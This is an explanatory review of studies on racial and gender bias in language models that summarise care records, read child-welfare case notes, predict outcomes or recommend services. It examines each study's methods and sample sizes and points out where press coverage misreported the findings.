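Rickman generated 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs, and Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* repeats the mistake.

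Some coverage also misrepresented what councils are using. LSE said that over half of England's councils use language models, but that it is unclear which models. Shein (2025) wrote in *Study*, an eWeek news story, that more than half of councils use systems that "may downplay" women's health needs. Technology Magazine reported that the systems these councils use are "systematically underplaying" women's health concerns while amplifying men's. Rickman tested Gemma on a research computer, and the study does not show that any council uses it. Gemma also invented few diagnoses, which counts against the claim that it amplified men's problems.

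Academic writing has also changed the findings. According to *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, Gemma kept objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk for a man but softened the same facts into "emotional sensitivity and anxiety" for a woman. None of the paired Gemma examples in Rickman's tables matches this description. BART was the model that used "emotional" significantly more for women, but it used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women.

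Google said its teams would examine the findings, according to Technology Magazine. The company also pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, when the model was already in its third. The magazine adds that Google has never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes.

The point about generations is fair, because the results don't show how later versions behave. But they don't show that Google fixed the problem either, and the benchmarks suggest that a newer model can be worse. The point about medical use matters less, because Gemma is openly available and a supplier could build it into a summarising tool whatever Google recommends.

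### Newer models and other groups

Both main models in the study date from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. Studies of newer models still find large differences between them, though on other tasks. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) compares models on an "inclusivity index" for women and for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.065 for women and 0.275 for men, a significant difference, while the gaps for Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4.1 Fast could be due to chance. This paper didn't use care records, so a council can't use these scores to judge which model would summarise its files most fairly.

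Researchers have also swapped gender in real hospital notes. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* used 10,000 prompts to ask OpenAI's GPT-4o for possible diagnoses based on 50 notes on heart patients. It concluded that the model was biased against women. The study complements Rickman's by checking the model's answers against each patient's actual diagnosis on leaving hospital. However, a model that diagnoses men and women differently may still summarise their notes alike.

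*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of summaries for other groups. It used 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the main chapters of their lives. Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B, summarised each interview five times and listed the person's core values. The transcripts averaged about 3,500 words, seven times the length of the longest text in Rickman's study.

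In one part of the study, Subbiah and colleagues compared each summary with what the person had said. Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of white men stayed closer in meaning to the original than its summaries of white women did. But the men and women had told different stories, so the gap could be due to their gender, what they talked about, or both.

Another part of the study came closer to a counterfactual test. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt giving the person's race and gender, and checked whether the list of values changed. With this sentence, Llama 3.1 8B listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women, and all three models were less likely to credit Black men with self-awareness or growth.

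The "hard work" result for Llama 3.1 8B seems to conflict with Rickman's finding that its direct predecessor, Llama 3, treated men and women alike. But the tasks were quite different. Rickman's texts described practical needs and mentioned gender only in passing, whereas Subbiah and colleagues stated the person's identity outright and asked what gave that person's life meaning, which leaves more room for stereotypes. They also tested the 20 most common values for each of four groups, or 80 comparisons per model, so a few shifts would probably appear by chance. The result for Black men is more convincing because it recurred in all three models.

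Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries. They found gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men than of women (33% versus 8% for Llama 3.1 8B). They also rated women as seeming more competent than men in all three models' summaries. Although this is flattering in a life story, a summary in a needs assessment that makes a woman seem more capable than she is could reduce the care she receives, as in the case of the 84-year-old woman Gemma described as "independent".

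The psychologists repeatedly noticed that the models left out or glossed over painful events. One man had early success at school before an addiction linked to his family, but a summary said his whole life had revolved around addiction. Summaries of another interview consistently left out the death of the person's brother. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, but the models didn't mention it. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that post-training for safety may have taught the models to avoid the subject. They don't show that such omissions are more common for women than for men, but a social worker who relied on such a summary could miss the abuse.

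## Do models that read case notes treat racial groups differently?

Some do, depending on the task. In the largest study of real case notes, all four name-finding programs missed Black people's names more often than white people's. When the same researchers added the notes to a risk score, the overall racial gap in its errors did not grow. Few other teams have made such comparisons, partly because case notes are confidential.

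### Words in 3.1 million notes

*Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field, Coston and colleagues, 2023) analysed 3,105,071 contact notes from one unnamed US county. Caseworkers, supervisors and outside service providers wrote the notes between about 2010 and late 2020, mostly to log phone calls and visits. The researchers compared Black and white families using the race that workers had entered in the county's records, which may differ from how people would have described themselves.

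They first compared the amount of text about Black and white families, and neither group consistently had more. When someone reported a family, the notes averaged 1,485 words for Black families and 1,324 for white families. But once the county had opened a case, workers wrote more per day about white families (70 words, compared with 51 for Black families).

The vocabulary differed more. Words such as "belt", "bus" and "shelter" were overrepresented in notes on Black families, and "heroin", "anxiety" and "therapist" in notes on white families. Much of this difference probably reflects the reasons for the reports. To separate style from content, the researchers looked at near-synonyms and found a preference for "whooped" over "spanked" and "informed" over "stated" in notes on Black families.

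Social workers often quote families in their case notes, with or without quotation marks, so notes on Black families often contain African American English.

### Names that a program misses

Named entity recognition is the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. An agency could use it to list everyone who appears in a long file. Field and colleagues tested four ready-made programs on clients whose names were already in the county's records, counting only notes in which the name appeared. These are the shares of full names that the programs missed in notes on open cases:

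| Program | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 27.2% | 22.0% |
| NLTK | 21.4% | 16.8% |
| Flair, trained on the OntoNotes collection | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Flair, trained on the CoNLL collection | 2.8% | 1.1% |

Every gap was statistically significant. The most accurate program had the smallest gap in percentage points, yet it missed Black clients' names two and a half times as often as white clients' names. With first names alone, spaCy missed 39% of Black clients' names and 27% of white clients'. The programs tended to miss uncommon spellings, such as "Emilie", and names that are also ordinary words, such as "Precious".

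A missed name can do harm even if the case notes contain no hostile language. Suppose a court orders a child's removal on a Friday evening, and the worker on duty uses software to list every relative in the file. An aunt called Precious, who collects the child from school each week, appears in eleven notes, but the software doesn't recognise her name in any of them. Everything on the list is true, so nothing on it would prompt the worker to check it again, and the child spends the weekend with strangers.

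Field and colleagues mention this risk to placements with relatives, though they did not observe any placements. Their percentages count each note separately, but a program has many chances to find someone who appears in many notes. Those extra chances help less if the program makes the same mistake with that person's name each time.

Agencies also use such programs to remove names before sharing notes. If a program misses Black names more often, it protects Black families' privacy less well and leaves a clue to their race. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that language models could infer American voters' self-reported race from their names with up to 84.7% accuracy.

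### Linking words to people

A program that summarises a file also has to work out who each sentence is about. "She relapsed in March" has different consequences depending on whether "she" is the mother or an aunt. Field and colleagues tested software that links mentions of the same person, using 49 hand-labelled notes mostly about Black families and 31 mostly about white families.

The results were inconclusive. After extra training on medical notes, one program scored 43.6% on the notes about Black families and 41.2% on those about white families. After extra training on the county's own notes, it scored higher on the notes about white families, at 68.2% compared with 66.8%. Neither difference was significant.

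The version trained on the county's notes found slightly more of the problems in notes on Black families (83.6% against 81.6%) and slightly fewer of the treatments (83.9% against 86.1%), a category that includes services and sources of support. A tool that did this consistently would make Black families look more troubled and less supported, but 80 notes are too few to show that this one does.

### Adding notes to a risk score

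When someone reports a child to the county, a tool scores the report from 1 to 20 on how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years. The original tool used facts from databases, such as earlier reports and jail records. Field and colleagues built one version from 818 such facts and another that also used counts of 1,000 informative words in the previous year's notes. They treated the highest-scoring quarter of children as flagged.

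Adding the notes made the score slightly better at ranking children by risk. It also reduced the racial gap in false alarms, which are cases where the score flagged a child whom the county did not later remove. The false alarm rate was 1.09 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children without the notes, and the gap fell to 0.35 points when they were included. Field and colleagues concluded that the notes did not increase racial disparities overall and might reduce them.

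However, only 4,133 of the 14,417 test records came with any notes. Among these, the gap in false alarms more than doubled:

| Records with notes | Score without text | Score with text |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, Black children | 33.4% | 43.6% |
| False alarms, white children | 30.7% | 37.4% |
| Missed removals, Black children | 40.6% | 28.2% |
| Missed removals, white children | 41.5% | 32.7% |

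The notes helped the tool find more of the children whom the county later removed, especially Black children, but they also produced more false alarms. The model tended to give higher scores to children with notes, whether or not the county later removed them. Because the tool always flags a quarter of children, this pushed children without notes out of the flagged group. White children were more likely to have notes (33% against 27%), which may help explain why the overall gap shrank while the gap among children with notes grew.

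A family can thus score higher because the agency has written about it before. Field and colleagues warn that this could lead to repeated investigations of the same families. They consider that risk, along with the loss of privacy and transparency, more serious than racial bias in this tool.

### What newer models change

These programs predate today's language models. The most modern one in the risk test, RoBERTa, could read only the last 512 tokens of a family's notes and did worse than simple word counts. ChatGPT had just appeared, but the researchers could not send it confidential files.

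Current models can read far longer files, and agencies can run capable ones on their own computers. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026), a locally run model with 20 billion parameters identified the types of drug involved in child maltreatment investigations. Experts reviewed 900 cases and found 92% to 100% of its labels correct, depending on the drug category. A model with this overall accuracy can still make more mistakes about one racial group.

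Language models still miss some names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models on 200 common American first names and about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, organisation, mineral, syndrome or bacterium. GPT-5 recognised 97% of the common names but only 72% of the confusable ones. A Flair program, from the same family as the best performer in the county test, recognised 83% of the confusable names, so replacing an older tool with a language model may not help. The study did not compare racial groups.

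The way models split names into tokens is one possible source of racial differences. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) examined the vocabularies of twelve models in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* In their example, "Emily" may be a single token, while "Emilee" becomes "Emi" and "lee". Among fairly common names, 47.2% of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 17.6% of those associated with Black people. A gap remained after they adjusted for the names' length and frequency. They did not test whether models overlook split names more often.

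Quoted speech may matter more than names when a model judges someone's character or mood. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about short invented texts. When a text was in African American English rather than standard English, the models were on average 15 percentage points more likely to call it angry and 77 points less likely to call it professional. Changing a white-associated name to a Black-associated one made them only about 1 point more likely to call the person aggressive. An agency that asks a model to flag hostile parents could therefore get different results depending on whether the worker quoted or paraphrased the parent.

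A test on real police records found much less bias. In *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins, Birks and Lloyd (2024) asked models to look for mental illness, drug misuse, alcohol dependence and homelessness in Boston officers' notes on encounters with the public. Changing the race or gender of the people described had very little effect beyond chance. The notes often state these circumstances outright, as in "she has a drinking problem and is homeless", so the questions leave less room for stereotypes than a question about tone would.

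### What notes can predict

A prediction can treat racial groups alike and still be useless. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which children in a Midwestern agency's care would return to their birth parents. They used scores from two standard risk assessments and, separately, the topics that software found in the casenotes of 277 families. They did not compare racial groups.

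The best program using risk scores was right 86.4% of the time. The published rates imply a test set of 44 families, 38 of which were reunited, so predicting reunification for every family would have been just as accurate. The program correctly identified only one of the six cases in which the child did not go home (16.7%).

The best program using casenote topics identified five of the 14 families that stayed apart (35.7%), but it also wrongly predicted that 16 of the 70 reunited families would stay apart. Its overall accuracy was 70.2%. Combining topics with risk scores did not help. The two sets of results come from different groups of families, and so few families stayed apart that the apparent advantage of the notes could be due to chance.

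Moon and colleagues conclude that casenotes are unsuitable for predicting how a case will end, partly because each note gives one writer's perspective. They cite police reports in which one officer described a home as in fair condition with food in it, and another described the same home as dirty with no food. They would rather use large collections of notes to study how the service works.

Their experiment is weaker evidence against today's language models because it reduced each family's notes, which averaged 3,299 words, to 19 numbers. A model that reads the full text might do better, although it would still be reading one writer's account.

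### Housing for 471 homeless people

Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) tested more recent models in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*. A charity's outreach workers had seen 471 homeless clients at least monthly from 2019 to 2021. The models had to predict the best placement each client reached by 2021: the street, somewhere temporary such as a hospital, a shelter or transitional housing, or permanent supportive housing.

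The researchers turned each client's database entry into a written description for the model. In some versions, they added a language model's summary of earlier casenotes. They measured fairness with a form of equality of opportunity that compares each group's rate of correct identification with the overall rate for the same outcome. A gap of 0.071 means an average difference of 7.1 percentage points.

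| Model | Accuracy | Mean gap | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, a standard prediction method | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| Llama 70B without extra training | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Llama 70B with extra training | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Llama 70B with extra training and summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |
| The same, plus a cue about past placements | 68.6% | 0.060 | 0.470 |

The model with the smallest mean gap was less accurate than random guessing among four outcomes. Its gap was small mainly because its predictions were poor for every group. Extra training on the charity's data made the model far more accurate but widened the gaps, and adding the summaries narrowed them again with almost no loss of accuracy. Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that case notes can make predictions both more accurate and fairer.

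The test set is too small to settle the question. It held 15% of the clients, or about 71 people, so the difference between 70.2% and 68.6% is roughly one person. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, which would leave around 14 women across four outcomes. One changed prediction could shift the women's rate for an outcome by 25 points or more.

The gaps also combine race and gender, and the racial differences were smaller than the gender differences. The fall from 0.071 to 0.021 therefore shows little about race in particular.

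The charity's notes were short, and names and detailed locations had been removed before the test. This took away indirect clues to race, but the client descriptions still included race and gender. Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out such attributes, but this did not consistently improve accuracy or fairness. They warn that longer, less redacted notes could introduce biases that theirs did not.

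The cue pointed the model to the client's best placement before 2019, which was the most useful predictor in the random forest. With the summaries, the cue raised the worst gap from 0.097 to 0.470 without changing accuracy, so an agency that checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Lee and colleagues suggest that past placements reflect unequal access to housing. But unequal access alone would not explain why the same cue reduced the worst gap from 0.209 to 0.157 when there were no summaries. The groups are so small that a few people could account for either change.

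### Why the studies disagree

The task makes a large difference. An unusual spelling directly affects whether a program recognises a name, but a risk score combines words from the notes with hundreds of other facts. Sample size also matters. The county study had hundreds of thousands of names per group, enough to detect a gap of one percentage point, while the housing study could easily miss a gap of ten points.

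Redaction also limits what a study can find. Field and colleagues masked names before they tested the risk score, so their test could not show how names affect a model's output. Boston's police publish their notes with "xxx" in place of names. Results from redacted notes may not apply when an agency gives a model its full files.

The studies also differ in what counts as a correct answer. In some, it is whether a name appears in a note, which a reader can check. In others, it is whether a child was removed or a client was housed. Those outcomes are also on record, but they reflect decisions by officials and landlords that may have been unfair.

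### When the training label is biased

A model trained to predict removals treats each past removal as the right answer. Suppose an agency receives reports about 100 Black children and 100 white children, and 20 in each group are in serious danger. Its workers remove all 40, along with 10 Black children and two white children who are not in danger. A model then learns to predict the workers' decisions perfectly.

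| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Children in serious danger | 20 | 20 |
| Children the workers removed | 30 | 22 |
| Children the model flags | 30 | 22 |
| Share of removals the model identifies | 100% | 100% |
| Flagged children who were not in danger | 10 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

If removals are treated as the correct outcomes, the model satisfies equality of opportunity and has no false alarms. Measured against actual danger, its false alarm rate is five times as high for Black children. A test for statistical parity would show that the model flags more Black children, but the agency could reply that more of them needed protection, and nobody could disprove that without a separate measure of danger.

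The county data contain an example of this ambiguity. Among children with the highest risk scores, Black children were later removed from their homes at a higher rate than white children. The tool may have underestimated the danger to Black children, or the county may have removed them more readily at the same level of danger. Field and colleagues acknowledge that removal may be a racially biased measure.

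Notes can tie a model even more closely to past decisions, because workers write them partly to justify what they decide. When Field and colleagues added notes from the investigation itself, their score for predicting whether the county would open a case rose from 77.2 to 86.1, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The most informative words included forms of "decision" and "hearing", so a model trained on such notes may partly be learning to recognise decisions that workers are already making.

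The same problem can deprive people of help. If landlords turn away Black tenants, some Black clients who are ready for housing will stay on the street, and a model that predicts this will count as accurate. A charity that then gives most of its help to the people most likely to find a home would disadvantage those clients again. The housing study used earlier placements as an input and later placements as the label, so discrimination in the local housing market could have affected both.

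Any gap that remains in the scores matters more when help is scarce. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, compare the chances that people in two groups will score above a cutoff. When scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is high, the ratio between those chances grows approximately as

$$D \propto \exp(t\,\rho\,\Delta)$$

where $t$ is the cutoff, $\rho$ is how accurately the scores rank people, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups' average risk, all in standard units. For example, suppose one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. With a cutoff at the other group's average, 69% of the first group and 50% of the second qualify, a ratio of 1.4. If there is only enough help for people two standard deviations above that average, the figures are 6.7% and 2.3%, a ratio of 2.9. With $\rho$ at 0.5 instead of 1, the ratio at the higher cutoff falls to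 about 1.8, because random errors let more of the lower-scoring group through.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B label 37,201 child welfare notes on 583 Toronto families by whether each one showed progress towards the family's goals. Families in the inner city had higher average risk scores than those in the outer districts (0.443 against 0.385), and the relative gap in selection rates grew as places became scarcer. The study compared districts rather than racial groups, and it simulated less accurate scores by adding random noise. If the difference in scores reflects real need, a more accurate ranking directs help to the families who need it most, but if it comes from biased labels, a model that reproduces those labels more accurately will make the allocation more unequal.

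## Do models stereotype when they invent cases or recommend services?

Researchers have found stereotypes both in the practice cases that models invent and in their recommendations about existing cases. Both tasks give a model much more freedom than writing a summary, which has to stay close to the file. In recommendations, changing a person's group label usually changes the advice only slightly, with a few large exceptions. Changing the words an earlier writer used about that person can change the advice much more.

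### Who needs help in invented stories

In *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from five models from about 2023: ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. None of the prompts mentioned race, gender or sexuality. Half asked for a story with no difference in power, such as one about a doctor working an overtime shift. The other half paired a more powerful character with a less powerful one, such as a doctor with a patient in need. The researchers inferred gender mainly from pronouns and estimated race from names.

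White characters made up an estimated 71% to 84% of the people in the first half, depending on the model and the setting. Other groups appeared more often once the story needed somebody to help. These counts come from the stories about work, in which the stronger character might be a doctor, a social worker or a mentor:

| Name | Times in the stronger role | Times in the weaker role |
|---|---|---|
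| John | 9,659 | 2,872 |
| Sarah | 6,822 | 5,193 |
| Maria | 333 | 4,087 |
| Priya | 0 | 490 |
| Juan | 0 | 186 |
| Jamal | 1 | 154 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 46 |

Sarah needed help more often than Maria did, so the models did not write only minority characters in that role. The imbalance is clearest in who gives help. Maria received it about 12 times as often as she gave it, while John gave it more than three times as often as he received it. In the school stories, Maria was a struggling student 13,580 times and a star student 364 times. In one of these stories, by Claude 2.0, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, and John tutors her in Spanish, her native language.

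Shieh and colleagues also report much larger ratios. For example, they calculate that a Latino boy in Claude 2.0's stories was about 1,300 times as likely to be the struggling student as the star student. A ratio that large can arise only if the model hardly ever gave a star student a Latino boy's name. Because a few more such stories would change the ratio drastically, the raw counts are a better guide.

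Some of the prompts were about social workers. Given one about finding community resources for a client in need, Claude 2.0 wrote a story about a social worker, Sara, and her client Jamal, a father of three who has lost his job. Sara arranges grocery deliveries, free summer meals for the children and a payment plan with the power company. Shieh and colleagues point out that Jamal makes no attempt to help himself. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a PaLM 2 story in which a social worker called Sarah finds an apartment for a client called Maria. In the work stories, gay or transgender characters appeared ten times as the person in need and never as the person helping.

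Jamal is so passive partly because the prompt specified a story about the social worker in at most 100 words, which left little room for anything the client did. Real clients may also differ from the general population, because poverty is more common in some groups, and the study did not compare the invented clients with actual caseloads. But neither point explains why the models almost never called a helper Maria or Jamal.

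### Invented patients

Medical cases allow a firmer comparison because researchers know roughly who gets each disease. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 1,000 patients for each of 18 diagnoses, using ten differently worded prompts. The racial mix of these patients differed significantly from American figures for every diagnosis, and the gender mix differed significantly for all but prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia.

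When GPT-4 invented patients, it often exaggerated real differences in who gets a disease. Sarcoidosis, a disease that causes patches of inflamed tissue, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. The model made 966 of its 1,000 sarcoidosis patients Black and 835 of them female. It also made most of its COVID-19 and colon cancer patients men, although both sexes get these diseases at similar rates. It created too few Hispanic and Asian patients overall, but too many with hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

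Zack and colleagues got much the same results at temperatures from 0 to 1, so the model's probabilities must already have been skewed, and word selection does not seem to be the main cause.

The researchers tested two instructions as remedies. Telling GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group made little difference. Telling it to avoid bias made it invent too many women and too many Black patients for every disease. The model also invented more white patients for most diseases when the prompt came from "a medical educator" in Canada, even though Zack and colleagues describe Canada's population as more racially diverse than that of the United States.

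A teacher who asks for one case would notice nothing wrong, since a Black woman with sarcoidosis is a realistic patient. The harm comes from repetition, because a student who has seen twenty such cases may be slow to think of the disease when a white man has it. Bakkum (2023) notes that medical teaching cases written by people also often oversimplify how a patient's identity relates to illness.

There is little research on bias in social work cases written by models. Shieh and colleagues' social worker prompts come closest. Teachers do use models to write cases. In *Social Work Educators Innovating With Generative AI* (2025), six educators recorded how they used ChatGPT in autumn 2023. Most used it to support their teaching, and they found it useful in 85% of interactions.

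In *Using ChatGPT to Support Case Study Development in Undergraduate Social Work Education*, Suclupe describes giving students a ChatGPT-generated case about a homeless client. It contained little about the client's history, strengths or social support, and the students noticed that it also lacked any housing history, cultural background or statement from the client. Suclupe had the students fill in these gaps as an exercise. One case can't show bias against a group, but a case with so little detail can lead whoever expands it, whether a student or another model, to rely on assumptions about homeless people.

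### Changing who the patient is

Zack and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 19 existing teaching cases, changing only the patient's race and gender. They chose cases in which neither should affect the list of likely diagnoses, but in seven cases the changes significantly affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis.

In one case, a sexually active teenager with a sore throat has glandular fever. GPT-4 ranked glandular fever first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Across all 19 cases, it recommended advanced scans 9% less often for Black patients than for white patients. The differences in specialist referrals were not significant.

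The bias sometimes ran in an unexpected direction. GPT-4 rated its agreement that a patient was exaggerating their pain on a scale from 1 to 5, averaging 3.84 for a white man and 2.24 for a Black woman. American doctors' notes show roughly the reverse, expressing more doubt about Black patients. Yet GPT-4's answers showed more suspicion of painkiller abuse for Black men than for women of any race. No group did worse in every case, so an average over many cases could hide all of these differences.

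Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, covered many more groups. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency department cases, and two doctors checked 200 of them. Each case had one version with no social details and 23 versions with a label such as "Black", "unhoused", "low-income" or "transgender woman". Nine other models answered four questions about every version, giving 432,000 answers. The bias score below is the average gap between answers for the labelled groups and answers for the unlabelled patient, as a percentage of the full scale.

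| Question | Least biased model | Most biased model |
|---|---|---|
| How urgent is the case? | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| What further tests does the patient need? | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Should the hospital admit the patient? | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Does the patient need a mental health assessment? | 2.2% | 25.0% |

The first three gaps are small, though some follow a worrying pattern. The models recommended advanced tests more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income patients. They rated Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients as slightly more urgent.

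The results for mental health assessments were different. In one case, a 45-year-old had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. Most of the models recommended a mental health assessment only when the patient had a label such as "gay/lesbian" or "transgender man". The two doctors who reviewed cases like this found no clinical reason for an assessment. Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen-2-72B and GPT-4o had the highest, and so worst, scores on this question, and the small Gemma 2 9B had the lowest.

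The label "heterosexual" had the same effect in four of the five examples that Omar and colleagues published. A doctor would not normally record the sexuality of someone with a bad back, so a model may treat any mention of it as relevant. Comparing labelled patients with an unlabelled one therefore mixes the effect of mentioning sexuality with prejudice. The mention alone can't explain the whole difference, however, because the models recommended assessments about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual ones.

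Omar and colleagues tested a possible remedy by challenging GPT-4o over 40 of its mental health recommendations. In 30 of them, it had openly cited the patient's group as a reason, for instance by arguing that such patients are vulnerable and that doctors overlook their needs. It withdrew 20 of these 30, but only four of the ten in which the label's influence was hidden. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the later journal version, reports that prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases, which matches the 20 out of 30. That figure overstates what a worker could expect, because the researchers already knew which recommendations to challenge. They also didn't check whether the model would abandon a sound recommendation when challenged.

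The journal version used 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models again made extra mental health recommendations for some groups and recommended more scans for richer patients.

### Care plans and yes-or-no decisions

A care plan resembles a social worker's writing more than a choice between four options does. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025) examined 9,600 nursing plans that GPT-4 wrote for a single scenario, in which a heart patient gets upset and insults a nurse who has failed to insert a drip. The researchers varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and home area to make 96 profiles, ran each one 100 times, and recorded which of eight themes each plan contained.

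Nearly all the plans included emotional support and communication, but other themes varied with the patient's profile. Plans for patients aged 65 or over were 1.62 times as likely to recommend family support as those for the youngest adults, and 1.33 times as likely to cover pain and medication. Family support was also more likely to be recommended for rural patients (1.23 times as likely) and less educated patients (1.10 times). Plans for women were 10% less likely than plans for men to include safety management. In the scenario, the patient has just insulted a nurse, so the model may have treated an angry man as more of a threat than an angry woman.

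Two experienced nurses then rated 500 of the plans on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.47, so most plans were good. Plans for men scored 0.34 points higher for safety than plans for women, the largest gap in the ratings. Urban patients' plans scored 0.09 points lower for safety than rural patients' plans, and income made no significant difference. These results barely support the claim, emphasised in the paper's discussion, that plans for socially advantaged groups were less safe. The study didn't vary race or test a remedy, and it used only one scenario, so its findings may not apply to other situations.

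For *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) worked with the Dutch agency for employment and social security. They gave 70 short requests, each with arguments for and against, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and measured the probability that the model would answer "yes". A few requests concerned matters familiar to social services, such as granting welfare, approving housing or approving an adoption. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, wrote the requests in English or Dutch, and either stated the person's background and gender or only implied them through a name.

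Both models tended to favour women, younger people and African Americans when the request stated these details. Across all 70 requests, the gap between the most and least favoured backgrounds was small, at 2.6 percentage points for GPT-4o in English and 3.7 in Dutch. Many requests had such an obvious answer that the applicant's stated background could not change it. On the closer decisions, the Dutch gap rose to 19.5 points, between African American and European American applicants, but this figure is based on only ten requests. When a name was the only clue, the gap on close decisions was 9.0 points in Dutch and 3.1 in English.

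Huijzer and Chen suggest that the preference for African Americans may be an overcorrection from post-training. The preference also fits the earlier finding that models can describe a group favorably when it is named but rate speakers of its dialect harshly. Other minorities were not favored in the same way. For example, GPT-3.5 was less likely to approve requests from Turkish applicants than from European Americans.

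The same study found almost no bias in summaries. The researchers had each model summarise the requests, removed words that revealed the person's group, and asked for a decision based on the summary alone. Only one demographic difference was significant, and with so many comparisons it could be due to chance. This doesn't contradict Rickman's finding about Gemma, because the models were different and the requests averaged only 120 words, so there was much less to leave out than in a care record.

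Huijzer and Chen also tried adding instructions to the decision prompts. The best version stated rules about equality, told the model it was an unbiased expert, and set out steps for reaching a decision. It narrowed the widest gap between groups by about 27% on average, so a ten-point gap would shrink to about seven points.

### Changing how the record describes the patient

All the experiments described so far change who the person is, so they test only the model's own associations. Huang and colleagues studied stigmatising language by changing how an earlier writer described the same patient. This tests more directly whether prejudice passes from a record into advice.

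Clinical experts wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain. They prepared up to 21 stigmatising changes for each note. Seven expressed doubt with words such as "insists" or "claims", seven blamed the patient, and seven insulted the patient's character. The team also varied names, ages, genders and other details to make 128 versions of each patient. With 15 versions of the wording, this gave 1,920 prompts per condition for each model. The nine models were newer than those in the other experiments and included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

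Each model chose one of four courses of action. For the fibromyalgia patient, only stressing the importance of following medical advice scored 0, offering a drug or completing the forms for adjustments at work scored 50, and doing both scored 100. Stigmatising language lowered the scores, more of it lowered them further, and expressions of doubt lowered them most. The effect varied considerably between models and was largest for Qwen and DeepSeek and smallest for GLM.

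The models also answered a questionnaire that measures clinicians' attitudes, with questions about how much they respected the patient and whether the patient was likely to manipulate staff. The answers became more negative for every model and every condition, even where the treatment advice stayed fairly stable. Blame had the strongest effect on these answers. A similar shift could affect the tone of a letter or assessment that a model drafts, even though a model doesn't have attitudes to patients in the way a doctor does.

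Stigmatising wording affected the results far more than the patient's name, age, gender, race or sexual orientation. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a stigmatising note could contain 21 altered phrases, while changing the patient's identity altered only a few words. But even a single stigmatising sentence shifted the results significantly.

Huang and colleagues say that they changed only the subjective framing, but some of their pairs of notes also differ in their facts. In the neutral sickle cell note, the patient has difficulty getting to an appointment because he has to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatising note also includes the three blocks, but not as the reason he "no-showed". It adds that he has been swearing at a nurse. The experiment therefore tests a mixture of loaded words, missing explanations and unflattering details. Prejudiced records probably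 contain the same mixture, but the results can't show how much of the effect came from words such as "claims" alone.

The team tested two remedies, each on the model that had shown the most bias for a given condition. Letting the model reason at length before answering reduced the bias but did not remove it, and helped less when the note contained a lot of stigmatising language. For Gemini on the cirrhosis case, the benefit almost disappeared at the highest level of such language. In the second remedy, the model rewrote the note in neutral language, following detailed definitions of doubt, blame and insult, and then made its decision from the new version. This worked less well than reasoning. The researchers conclude that models are poor at spotting stigmatising language even though it influences them. Neither remedy improved the attitude scores much.

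### How a model can ignore race and still pass on prejudice

Suppose a share $p_A$ of the files on group A contain a doubting phrase, compared with a share $p_B$ of the files on group B. The phrase lowers the probability that a model recommends a service by $d$. If the groups are otherwise alike and the model ignores the group label completely, the gap between them is still

$$d\,(p_A-p_B)$$

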